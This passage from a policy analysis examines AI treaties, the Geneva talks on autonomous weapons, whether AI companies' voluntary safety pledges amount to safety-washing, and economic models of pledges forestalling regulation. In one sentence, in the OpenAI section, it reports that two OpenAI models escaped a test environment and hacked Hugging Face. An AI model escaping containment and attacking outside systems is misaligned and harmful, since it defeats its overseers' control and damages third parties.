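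The convention is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, using the scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed. It creates no court, but a conference of the parties can recommend interpretations and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining. The convention does require governments to give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their human rights, and to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. But a frontier developer would have almost no duties under the treaty unless a national government chose to impose them.

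The convention does not bind anyone yet. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States. Only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, in May 2026. None of the fifteen member states that had signed in their own right had done so. Even if enough of them had ratified it in October, the waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until at least 2027.

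Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so ratifying added little to what companies there already had to do. Norway will also apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Britain and the United States signed on the first day but had not ratified two years later. They can make their declarations when they ratify, so they haven't missed a deadline.

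The best argument for the treaty's loose wording is that it kept the United States involved. A strict treaty without the United States would have done little about the leading developers, most of which have their headquarters there. The EU gave up strict coverage of companies in exchange for American participation, but so far the United States has signed the treaty without ratifying it. The present administration's rejection of global governance makes ratification unlikely.

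### A declaration and a treaty on military AI

The convention excludes national defence, so limits on military AI have to come from elsewhere. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November, the month of the Bletchley summit.

The declaration is not legally binding. The states that endorse it agree that their militaries should use AI in line with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential systems, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to shut down any that behave in unintended ways. It covers every military use of AI but prohibits no weapons. The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out.

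Supporters of a treaty want prohibitions. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Like the ban on nerve agents, the ban on targeting people would apply however reliable the weapon was. The second ban would leave more to judgment, since an army could argue that its system was predictable enough. An army could follow every recommendation in the American declaration and still deploy a weapon that picks out and kills people by itself.

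### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or regulates particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Most of them want binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour midway through the November conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October the CCW committee's chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

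The United States instead proposed five years of talks towards a nonbinding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). It argued that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already provides a framework. The Red Cross says this law doesn't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey shared the American position, which a senior diplomat said had hardened during 2026. Washington formally asked at least six countries for support over a preparatory text in September. One diplomat took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus, though the United States and Russia also proposed late deletions from the text.

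Some European governments backed both strict and looser proposals. France and Germany were among fifty states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Britain did not join them. By the time the conference opened, a Human Rights Watch campaigner was telling Reuters that all three countries proposed negotiating an instrument that might or might not be binding. France and Germany may have been looking for wording that Washington could accept. They had made a similar move in their 2023 paper with Italy on the AI Act.

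In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, traces the changes to the mandate.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Chair's proposal, October | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
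| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the majority had already given up the binding protocol as it made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. According to reports, its head of delegation explained that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. States now have until 2028 to draft an instrument, but they have not settled its legal status.

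ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, though this is truer of Russia. The United States had asked for five years and a result that would be nonbinding from the start, but it got two years and no decision on whether the result will be binding. The difference could matter if American policy changes. Otherwise, the consensus rule lets Washington veto a binding text in 2028 as easily as it could have in 2026.

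### Whether a declaration brings in the military powers

Critics of declarations argue that they reduce the pressure for a treaty. A government that faces public alarm about killer robots can endorse a declaration, tell voters that it has acted, and put off the harder decision about a treaty. In the critics' view, declarations also give states that might reluctantly have accepted a treaty an easier text to support, so the campaign for binding rules loses their support.

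The sponsors reply that the leading military powers would never join a treaty with prohibitions, and that a declaration those powers follow does more good than a ban signed mostly by countries that were never going to build the weapons.

The endorsements support only part of this reply. By the end of 2024, more than fifty states had endorsed the American declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all with substantial armed forces. Russia, China and India had not. Apart from the United States, which wrote it, the declaration therefore failed to attract the powers whose absence would most damage a treaty. When American officials predict that military powers will stay out of a treaty, they are partly describing their own government's decision.

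Still, American participation has some value because few countries have a larger share of the world's military AI, and the United States might not join a treaty. Løvold thinks supporters will now have to pursue a treaty outside the conventional weapons talks, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. That would remove Russia's veto, but the treaty would not bind Russia or any other state that declined to join.

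The critics' argument also has a problem, because support for binding rules looks strong three years after the declaration. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. France and Germany endorsed the declaration and still called for negotiations. Support might have been greater without the declaration, but one state could still have blocked all the others in Geneva, so the veto explains the result there better than any loss of interest in a treaty does.

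### Substitute or first step

A declaration looks like a substitute for a treaty if its sponsor produces it just as the treaty comes within reach. The American declaration doesn't fit that pattern well. The weapons talks were already about a decade old in 2023 and had produced no mandate to negotiate, so the declaration can't have caused the earlier deadlock. American delegates had also called for a nonbinding code of conduct in December 2021, which suggests a settled preference for nonbinding measures.

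A sponsor's behavior when a treaty mandate comes up is better evidence of whether it saw its declaration as a first step. If it did, it would be expected to support the next step, or at least let others take it. In 2026 the United States worked to weaken the preparatory text and then asked for a nonbinding result. France and Germany were willing to negotiate further, though they wavered about the form. Some endorsers may therefore have seen the declaration as a first step even if its sponsor saw it as a final position.

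The Biden administration launched the declaration in 2023, and the Trump administration opposed the treaty mandate in 2026, so that opposition is weaker evidence of the declaration's original purpose. However, the United States also requested a code of conduct in 2021, under Biden, so its resistance to a binding treaty did not begin with Trump.

The declaration's wording fits either reading. Endorsing states undertake to promote its measures without prejudice to related discussions elsewhere, which leaves room for a treaty but commits nobody to seek one. The declaration also has no equivalent of the White House clause that kept the companies' commitments in effect until regulations arrived. The proposal the United States took to Geneva was less neutral, since it would have ruled out a binding result before the talks began. The Council of Europe's convention has the most promising wording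 of these texts, because it allows for further instruments and directs the parties to consider supplementing it. But the parties can't use those provisions until enough governments ratify the convention.

Russia did the most to weaken the Geneva mandate, but it isn't safety-washing, because it never endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI and claims no credit for restraint. The charge has more basis against the United States, which sponsored the declaration and then resisted enforceable limits. However, the United States has opposed them openly and, according to reports from Geneva, bases its case against new rules on existing humanitarian law. If American officials start citing the declaration as a reason why the 2028 instrument need not be binding, critics will have much better evidence that the declaration is a substitute for a treaty.

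## Telling strategic safety-washing from a principled preference for flexible rules

American officials have openly preferred a nonbinding code of conduct for autonomous weapons since 2021. A government or company can take the same view of AI regulation in general, and sign pledges and oppose bills for that reason. Critics who say a signatory signed to forestall legislation therefore have to rule out an honest preference for rules that are easier to change.

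### The case for flexible rules

People who prefer flexible rules usually point to how fast the technology changes. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) says that public regulation works on a much slower timescale than AI progress. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would pass that threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either supervise many models or keep raising the threshold.

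But a statute can let an agency raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use computing power only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, and update the threshold over time. Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed with Hadfield that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one, rather than let companies regulate themselves. Someone who sincerely worries about outdated statutes should be open to a short law that leaves the details to an agency.

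Regulators also know less than developers do. Companies pay specialists more than agencies can, and von Knebel, in a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, adds that anticipating new risks may require working close to the people who build the models. But part of the gap exists because companies withhold information, and a legal duty to disclose would narrow it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In nine of them, the experts named control of information as an important way for the industry to influence policy. One example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

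Companies don't always share what they know when officials ask, either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study counted citations, so it would largely miss an engineer's first-hand account of how a model behaves.

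*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the related worry that poorly informed lawmakers will take advice from dominant technology companies with interests of their own. That is a good reason to pay for independent expertise, but it hardly favors pledges over binding rules, because under the Seoul pledge the companies write the thresholds as well as giving the advice.

Early rules can also lock in bad tests, and Anthropic's experience with its own policy is good evidence of this. When it loosened the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time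 they end. If a law from 2023 had prescribed the quick tests, companies would still have to run them, even though they now settle very little about the risk.

Legislators can avoid this by requiring an independent assessor to judge the evidence, without prescribing the test in the law. That makes the rule vaguer, and companies object to vagueness too. Meta, for example, complained that SB 1047 would hold it to standards that didn't exist. Either complaint can be fair, but a company that rejects precise rules as premature and general rules as vague has left lawmakers no rule it would accept.

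Another objection to binding rules is that they can conflict. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would use up resources better spent on safety. He proposed that states copy one another's laws, which answers the objection without weakening the rules. OpenAI had proposed a different solution a year earlier in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, which asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

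Accepting the EU Code, which is backed by a binding law, would have spared companies duplicate work. Accepting the federal agreement would have let a company satisfy a state law with a voluntary arrangement, lowering its costs partly by reducing its obligations.

Finally, strict rules can favour large, established companies, because audits and monitoring take a smaller share of their budgets. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as SB 53 does by requiring safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. But an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The argument is also odd coming from the biggest companies, which would benefit if a law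 held back their smaller rivals. A large company that uses it is either being public-spirited or has another objection that matters more to it.

### Why signing a pledge and opposing a bill proves little

A company that believed all this would sign a pledge, as the best rule available, and oppose a rigid bill. So would a company that wanted no rules at all, because the pledge is a small burden and the bill might be a large one. Either motive would therefore produce roughly the pattern that critics cite most often.

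Support for regulation is ambiguous too. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that some companies may sincerely put public safety first. Others may see a political advantage in backing rules when a competitor is behaving unpopularly, or may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though none of them worked at a company developing general-purpose models at the time.

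All five arguments for flexibility, though, are objections to particular kinds of law. Someone who holds them sincerely should be able to name a law they would accept, so asking for one is a partial test of motive.

### Seven tests of motive

**Does the signatory object when lawmakers write its own pledge into law?** A company that says it already follows a practice can hardly call that practice unworkable. If the company is sincere, it also has a reason to welcome the law, which would stop rivals from undercutting it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular field. Suitable binding standards on both companies help them commit to safety and improve both safety and performance. A weak standard on the second company alone can make the product less safe, which counts against regulating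 only the uses of AI.

This test can mislead because few bills merely restate a pledge. SB 1047, for instance, also added auditors and penalties. A company's support for a bill also proves little if the bill is mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills enacted by June 2026 were modest and mirrored industry practice.

One test is whether a signatory proposes binding rules of its own. A company that drafts a law gives opponents something to hold it to, and the law might pass. But the draft may be weak. OpenAI's federal blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, yet the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator could not block the model, and that the company could release it anyway if the agency missed a deadline. The key provisions in any such draft are the consequences for a company that fails to meet its requirements.

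**Does the company say the same thing in public and in private?** Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite two press reports for this, including Perrigo's on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so the study adds little independent evidence. Private lobbying papers also tend to sound more hostile than public statements because lobbyists write them to get particular clauses changed. A company that openly opposes every rule would easily pass this test.

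**Do a company's trade associations oppose what it supports?** One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A member company can then support a bill publicly while its association works to defeat it, and lawmakers may mistake the association's view for an industry consensus. But companies join associations for many reasons and can lose internal votes, so public dissent from an association is better evidence of a company's position than membership is.

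Executives' political donations present a similar problem. OpenAI praises state legislation while its president helps fund a super PAC that wants to override it (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei gave that sum to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political giving before the midterm elections, but this total combines donors who want different laws.

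**Does it accept outside checks?** Outside checks are most useful when the reviewer can publish bad news and the company can't choose a friendlier one. Anthropic's revised policy promises outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, by experts with no major conflicts of interest. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and it said at the time that its current models did not yet require a review. Refusing outside checks doesn't prove safety-washing either, since a company may have good security reasons for restricting access to its model weights.

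**Has the company made a real sacrifice?** After OpenAI judged that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, it paused some internal work on the model until it had better security. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for such losses, and greater trust from customers may make up for the money spent. The company may also have needed the safeguards anyway to protect itself.

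**Does a company's position shift when a law becomes likely?** A company that wants to forestall law would offer more voluntary commitments as the threat of law grew and fewer as it faded. But danger and political pressure often rise together. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that AI companies' lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026 as regulation became more likely, but the models also became much more capable in those months. Periods when the political threat receded and the danger did not are more informative. During one such period, which began in the United States in January 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state rules and Anthropic lobbied to keep them.

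### An example with invented figures

Suppose that 100 of 200 signatories are safety-washers and the other 100 have a principled preference for flexible rules. If 60% of the safety-washers and 20% of the principled signatories would oppose a law that restates their own pledge, the opponents would be 60 safety-washers and 20 principled signatories. Learning that a signatory opposes such a law would then raise the probability that it is a safety-washer from 50% to 75%.

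Now suppose that 10% of washers and 50% of principled signatories would offer binding text of their own. Among the 80 opponents, 6 washers and 10 principled signatories would do so. If a signatory has opposed the law and offered its own text, the chance that it is a washer is 6 in 16, or 37.5%.

The general method is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two percentages for each piece of evidence. Here that gives 1 × (60/20) × (10/50) = 3/5, or three washers for every five principled signatories. By the same method, if 70% of washers and 60% of principled signatories would sign a pledge and oppose at least one AI bill, learning that a company had done both would raise the chance that it was safety-washing only from 50% to 54%.

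The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Chance of safety-washing after both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| 40% of principled signatories would oppose the law, instead of 20% | 23% |
| 30% of washers would offer binding text, instead of 10% | 64% |
| 80% of signatories are washers at the start | 71% |
| 20% of signatories are washers at the start | 13% |

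The multiplication also assumes that opposing the law does not affect the chance of offering text among signatories with the same motive. That is probably wrong, because a washer fighting a strict bill has an extra reason to draft a mild alternative. If 40% of the washers that opposed the law would offer text, and half of the principled opponents still would, the chance of washing is 71%, so the offer would hardly help the company's case.

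Nobody has measured these percentages for real signatories. Two people who agree on everything a company has done can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they started with different suspicions, or if one of them thinks binding text is easy to offer. The calculation also leaves out mixed motives, which large companies probably have.

### OpenAI

Up to the spring of 2026, OpenAI's record fits an attempt to forestall binding rules better than a preference for flexible ones. It asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, and asked California to count such cooperation as compliance. It also backed the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for disasters. This support is the hardest to explain as a preference for flexibility, because liability is already one of the more flexible kinds of law. Courts decide case by case what was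 reasonable, and can consider what the industry knew at the time.

OpenAI's position then changed. In August 2026 it asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor their models during training and testing, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment and a requirement to evaluate a model's alignment before deployment among the proposed rules. In the proposal, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. He also wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", as critics had been saying about the Seoul commitments for two years.

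Lehane attributed the change to the models' growing abilities. This is plausible, because in July two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But politics would also explain the timing. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Lehane's team had been saving up policy proposals since August to release after the midterm elections, when the company expected a less friendly Washington. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, The Star, 2026), and investors may like a company that looks responsible.

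The content of the proposals is slightly better evidence of OpenAI's motives than their timing. OpenAI wanted companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into, a duty that would have covered its own most embarrassing incident. However, it had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted the law to require, so competitors might have had to spend more to comply. Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against the bill in 2025. If OpenAI had changed its mind about SB 53, Lehane could have said so, as he did about the four newer bills.

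The evidence since the summer does not show whether the motive is strategic or principled. OpenAI could make its position clearer in 2027 by backing a bill that lets the government stop a release, a power missing from its own blueprint.

### Anthropic

Anthropic passes more of these tests than the other three signatories. It proposed binding duties in 2024, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and lobbied against the moratorium on state laws even though that angered the White House. A company that wanted to avoid binding rules would be very unlikely to do all three. It is less clear whether Anthropic wants such rules mainly for safety or partly to get ones that suit it.

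Anthropic does less well on consistency between its public and private statements. In June 2026 it publicly proposed that the government should have legal authority to block or delay dangerous models, according to Quartz (2026). Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that it also urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. The draft bill it then circulated confidentially was weaker on both points. Anthropic called the draft a starting point, but negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic opened with less than it had asked for in public.

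Anthropic's loosening of its own policy is harder to classify. It listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, but a company that had made a pledge to forestall law would also weaken it once the threat of law had faded. Anthropic said that some safeguards were beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

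Anthropic also said that it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but had chosen not to. This counts in its favour, because a company interested only in its reputation would more likely have formally kept the promise while making it require very little. Even so, the change left Anthropic free to keep developing models in circumstances where it had once promised to stop.

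The tests therefore provide strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic is trying to prevent regulation, but they don't rule out that it is trying to shape regulation to its advantage.

### Meta

Meta's record supports the charge more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's does. After signing the Seoul commitments, Meta objected to SB 1047's duties on testing and safeguards, rejected the EU Code and funded committees that back industry-friendly candidates. It is not known to have offered, in any of these disputes, a binding rule on frontier safety that it would accept.

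Meta has been fairly candid. It says much the same in public as in its letters to lawmakers, and its worry about how SB 1047 would affect open models was specific and had some support from outside the company. An honest opponent of most AI regulation would leave a similar record, and could sign pledges because it favours voluntary rules. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. That spending shows how much Meta cares about policy, but not whether its position is principled or strategic.

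The evidence leans slightly towards forestalling. VandeHei and Allen report that Meta has begun to strengthen its ties with Democrats, so the new Congress will be a useful test. If Meta starts endorsing mild bills in 2027 without explaining how its view of the science has changed, its earlier objections will look more like a judgment about which rules it could avoid.

### The British government

The tests need some adjusting for a government, because it can write its own pledge into law. Britain's government has not done so with Labour's 2024 promise, though the government's cyber security clause is binding text on a narrower subject.

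A principled preference for flexible rules doesn't explain this record well, because the manifesto promised the opposite. Ministers have since moved towards favouring flexible rules, and Narayan's argument that inspectors matter more than statutes is a version of that view. But the reasons Labour sources gave privately for the delay concerned Washington and the AI companies, not flexibility. The government's position shifted when American policy did, which would normally count against it under the seventh test.

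Safety-washing doesn't explain the record well either, because ministers have quietly sought powers over foreign developers. Britain probably meant its promise, found that keeping it would annoy a more powerful ally, and has not admitted that it may never keep it, a situation that the invented figures leave out. Confirming this would require knowing what ministers would do if Washington stopped objecting. If the next Congress passes a frontier safety law and Britain still has no bill a year later, its dependence on the United States will no longer be a good excuse.

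## Whether voluntary pledges reduce the demand for law

A pledge can delay a law even if the signatory never meant it to. People who want a law may see that companies have already promised much of what it would require, and settle for the promise or for a milder law. Researchers call this crowding out, which happens when soft law, such as a pledge, reduces the demand for hard law or makes it less strict.

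Nearly all the research on whether voluntary pledges reduce the demand for law comes from outside AI. Economists have modelled this effect for pollution since the 1990s, and political scientists have tested it with surveys about environmental promises. How far their results apply to AI depends mostly on whether the public can judge how much a pledge is worth, and on whether public opinion is what holds AI laws back.

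### How a pledge can make a campaign not worthwhile

The best-known model, in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), starts from the fact that campaigning for a law takes effort and money. People have to learn how pollution affects them, work out which policies would help, agree on a strategy and then lobby.

In a 1998 version of a paper by Maxwell and colleagues, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for regulation. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The firms then produce and sell under the resulting limits. Firms can therefore prevent a law by cutting just enough at the start that citizens don't find a campaign worth the effort. Some firms are open about this. The paper quotes the technical director of an appliance makers' association, who thought "the only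 way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, and a campaign for it would cost them 30 and be certain to succeed. Campaigning would therefore gain them 70. If companies make and keep a pledge worth 70, a campaign would bring citizens only another 30 of benefit at a cost of 30, so they have no reason to start one. The pledge prevents the law but leaves citizens as well off as if they had campaigned.

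Suppose citizens believe the pledge is worth 70, but the companies deliver only 20. Citizens still don't campaign, so they get 20 when they could have had 70.

| What citizens believe the pledge is worth | What it is really worth | Do they campaign? | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| 70 | 70 | No | 70 |
| 70 | 20 | No | 20 |
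| 20 | 70 | Yes | 100 − 30 = 70 |

Citizens lose 50 only because the pledge appears to be worth more than it is. Forestalling the law does them no harm in the third row, where the companies keep their word. Citizens who distrust a sound pledge, as in the last row, also lose nothing, though the companies then face a law they had tried to make unnecessary. Citizens would gain from paying for an audit that exposed the gap between the pledge's apparent and actual worth. If the audit cost 10, they could still campaign afterwards and end up with 60.

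Few campaigns are certain to succeed. If the pledge stays in place when a campaign fails, citizens will campaign only if *p* × (*L* − *v*) is greater than *c*, where *p* is the campaign's chance of success, *L* is the value of the law, *v* is the value of the pledge and *c* is the cost of the campaign. If the law is worth 100, the campaign costs 30 and the chance of success is 50%, a pledge worth 40 is enough to stop them, because the expected gain from campaigning is then only 30. If the chance is 30%, they won't campaign even if the companies promise nothing.

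Political spending could affect what companies pledge even if it never changes anyone's mind about AI. A super PAC that targets the sponsors of AI bills, as Leading the Future did with Alex Bores, makes campaigning for a law more expensive and less likely to succeed. Companies would then need to promise less to forestall a law.

Companies may also give up on forestalling a law if organising costs citizens almost nothing, because only a very demanding pledge would satisfy those citizens. The companies may prefer to fight the law instead. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that government subsidies for campaigners could therefore leave everyone worse off, because firms would stop offering voluntary cuts and both sides would spend money on lobbying.

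Companies also have to cooperate to forestall legislation. Each would rather leave the restraint to its rivals, so firms acting separately can prevent a law less often than firms that coordinate. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a shared emissions target or face a tax, and found that some firms have an incentive to take part despite this free-riding. The Seoul commitments are a little like this, because the signatories that published no safety framework still shared in whatever political goodwill the pledge earned.

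### Where AI pledges differ from the model

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that if firms do enough to prevent a campaign, citizens do at least as well as they would have by campaigning. But they assume that voluntary cuts are binding and that citizens can observe them. Their examples of binding cuts include cleaner production equipment, which a firm can't cheaply undo, and a contract that gives an environmental group the right to dictate how a company logs a forest.

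AI pledges are seldom like this, because companies can revise their safety frameworks and outsiders can rarely check the tests. An expensive system for protecting an AI system's weights is closer to the factory equipment in the model, because the company has already paid for it, but a promise to withhold a dangerous AI system lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. AI pledges can therefore easily lead to the outcome in the fourth row of the table.

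The reassuring conclusion is also about the citizens who decide whether to campaign, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people in countries whose citizens had no influence over the law or the pledge. Even for pollution, Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying contests produce weaker rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation can be even further from that ideal.

The paper's model of lobbying is useful for judging companies that sign pledges and then oppose bills. In the model, a firm that has already cut pollution lobbies harder against further cuts, because each one costs more than the last. Citizens lobby less hard for further cuts, because each one is worth less to them. A company could therefore keep its pledge honestly and lobby harder against a bill because it had done so. Under the paper's main assumptions, citizens still get more protection in total, because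 the pledge adds more protection than it removes from the eventual law.

However, the model measures only how much pollution firms cut, and assumes that voluntary and compulsory cuts are equally good and equally costly. It leaves out who sets the standard and who judges whether firms meet it, so it can't explain why a company might promise to do something but oppose a law requiring it, as happened with SB 1047.

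### Why the threat of law matters

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator negotiating with a polluter under the threat of legislation. The polluter compares the cost of an agreement with the cost of the law, allowing for the chance that the law never passes.

Suppose a law would cost a company 60. If the company thinks the law has a 10% chance of passing, it will accept a voluntary agreement that costs it up to 6. If it puts the chance at 80%, it will accept one that costs up to 48. A regulator that expects no law may accept a weak promise as better than nothing, but one that expects a law can hold out for more. The company will therefore offer more when a law is more likely, though the agreement also depends on which side has more bargaining power.

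If a pledge leads lawmakers to stop threatening a law, it also removes the company's reason to keep the pledge. This is a problem for voluntary AI frameworks, which companies can later abandon, but not for binding agreements. Anthropic's loosening of its policy in 2026 is consistent with this pattern, though the company also had reasons unrelated to politics.

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation reduced factories' releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict. Those releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat in each state by membership per head in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They also allowed for the possibility that pollution affects who joins such groups or moves to a state. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of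 goods their factories shipped.

This is decent evidence that firms restrain themselves when they fear regulation, but it isn't conclusive. A state with many environmentalists may also have workers, customers and neighbours who press factories to clean up. The evidence also doesn't show that the cuts prevented a law, which is what matters for crowding out.

A government-sponsored pledge was also tested in the same years. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut the seventeen chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, from 1988 levels. It offered publicity and some technical help but set no penalties. Emissions of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals on the federal list. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have read the programme as a warning of regulation to come. Critics accused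 the agency of overstating its results, and the difference could partly reflect which chemicals were easiest to cut.

Outsiders could argue about those figures because a law had required manufacturers since 1987 to report their releases of more than 400 chemicals. When the data became public in 1989, some companies' share prices fell, and the companies whose prices fell most later voluntarily cut their emissions more than others in their industries. AI companies that signed at Seoul had no equivalent duty to report in a common format what they had tested and found, so nobody could measure their restraint in the same way.

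Other economists doubt that voluntary agreements prevent much legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may turn to weak agreements because political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case, the pledge is a result of the missing law, not its cause. Some AI pledges fit this account well. Congress was already deadlocked when the White House announced the Joint Commitment of September 2026, and Britain's lack of an AI bill has more to do with the US government than with any company's pledge.

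Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, shows that some agreements could raise the cost of compliance and leave society worse off. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), which models regulators, companies and boycotts together, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A two-year delay that may be tolerable for packaging waste is harder to accept for frontier AI, because the models a law was meant to cover may be obsolete by the time it passes.

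### Experiments on public opinion

These models assume that people respond to a pledge by wanting law less. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, researchers had rarely asked whether corporate promises change what voters want. One exception was the work of Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

Researchers ran experiments with three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Each group learned about companies' voluntary programmes and then gave its views on regulation. The proposed rules included a complete ban on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

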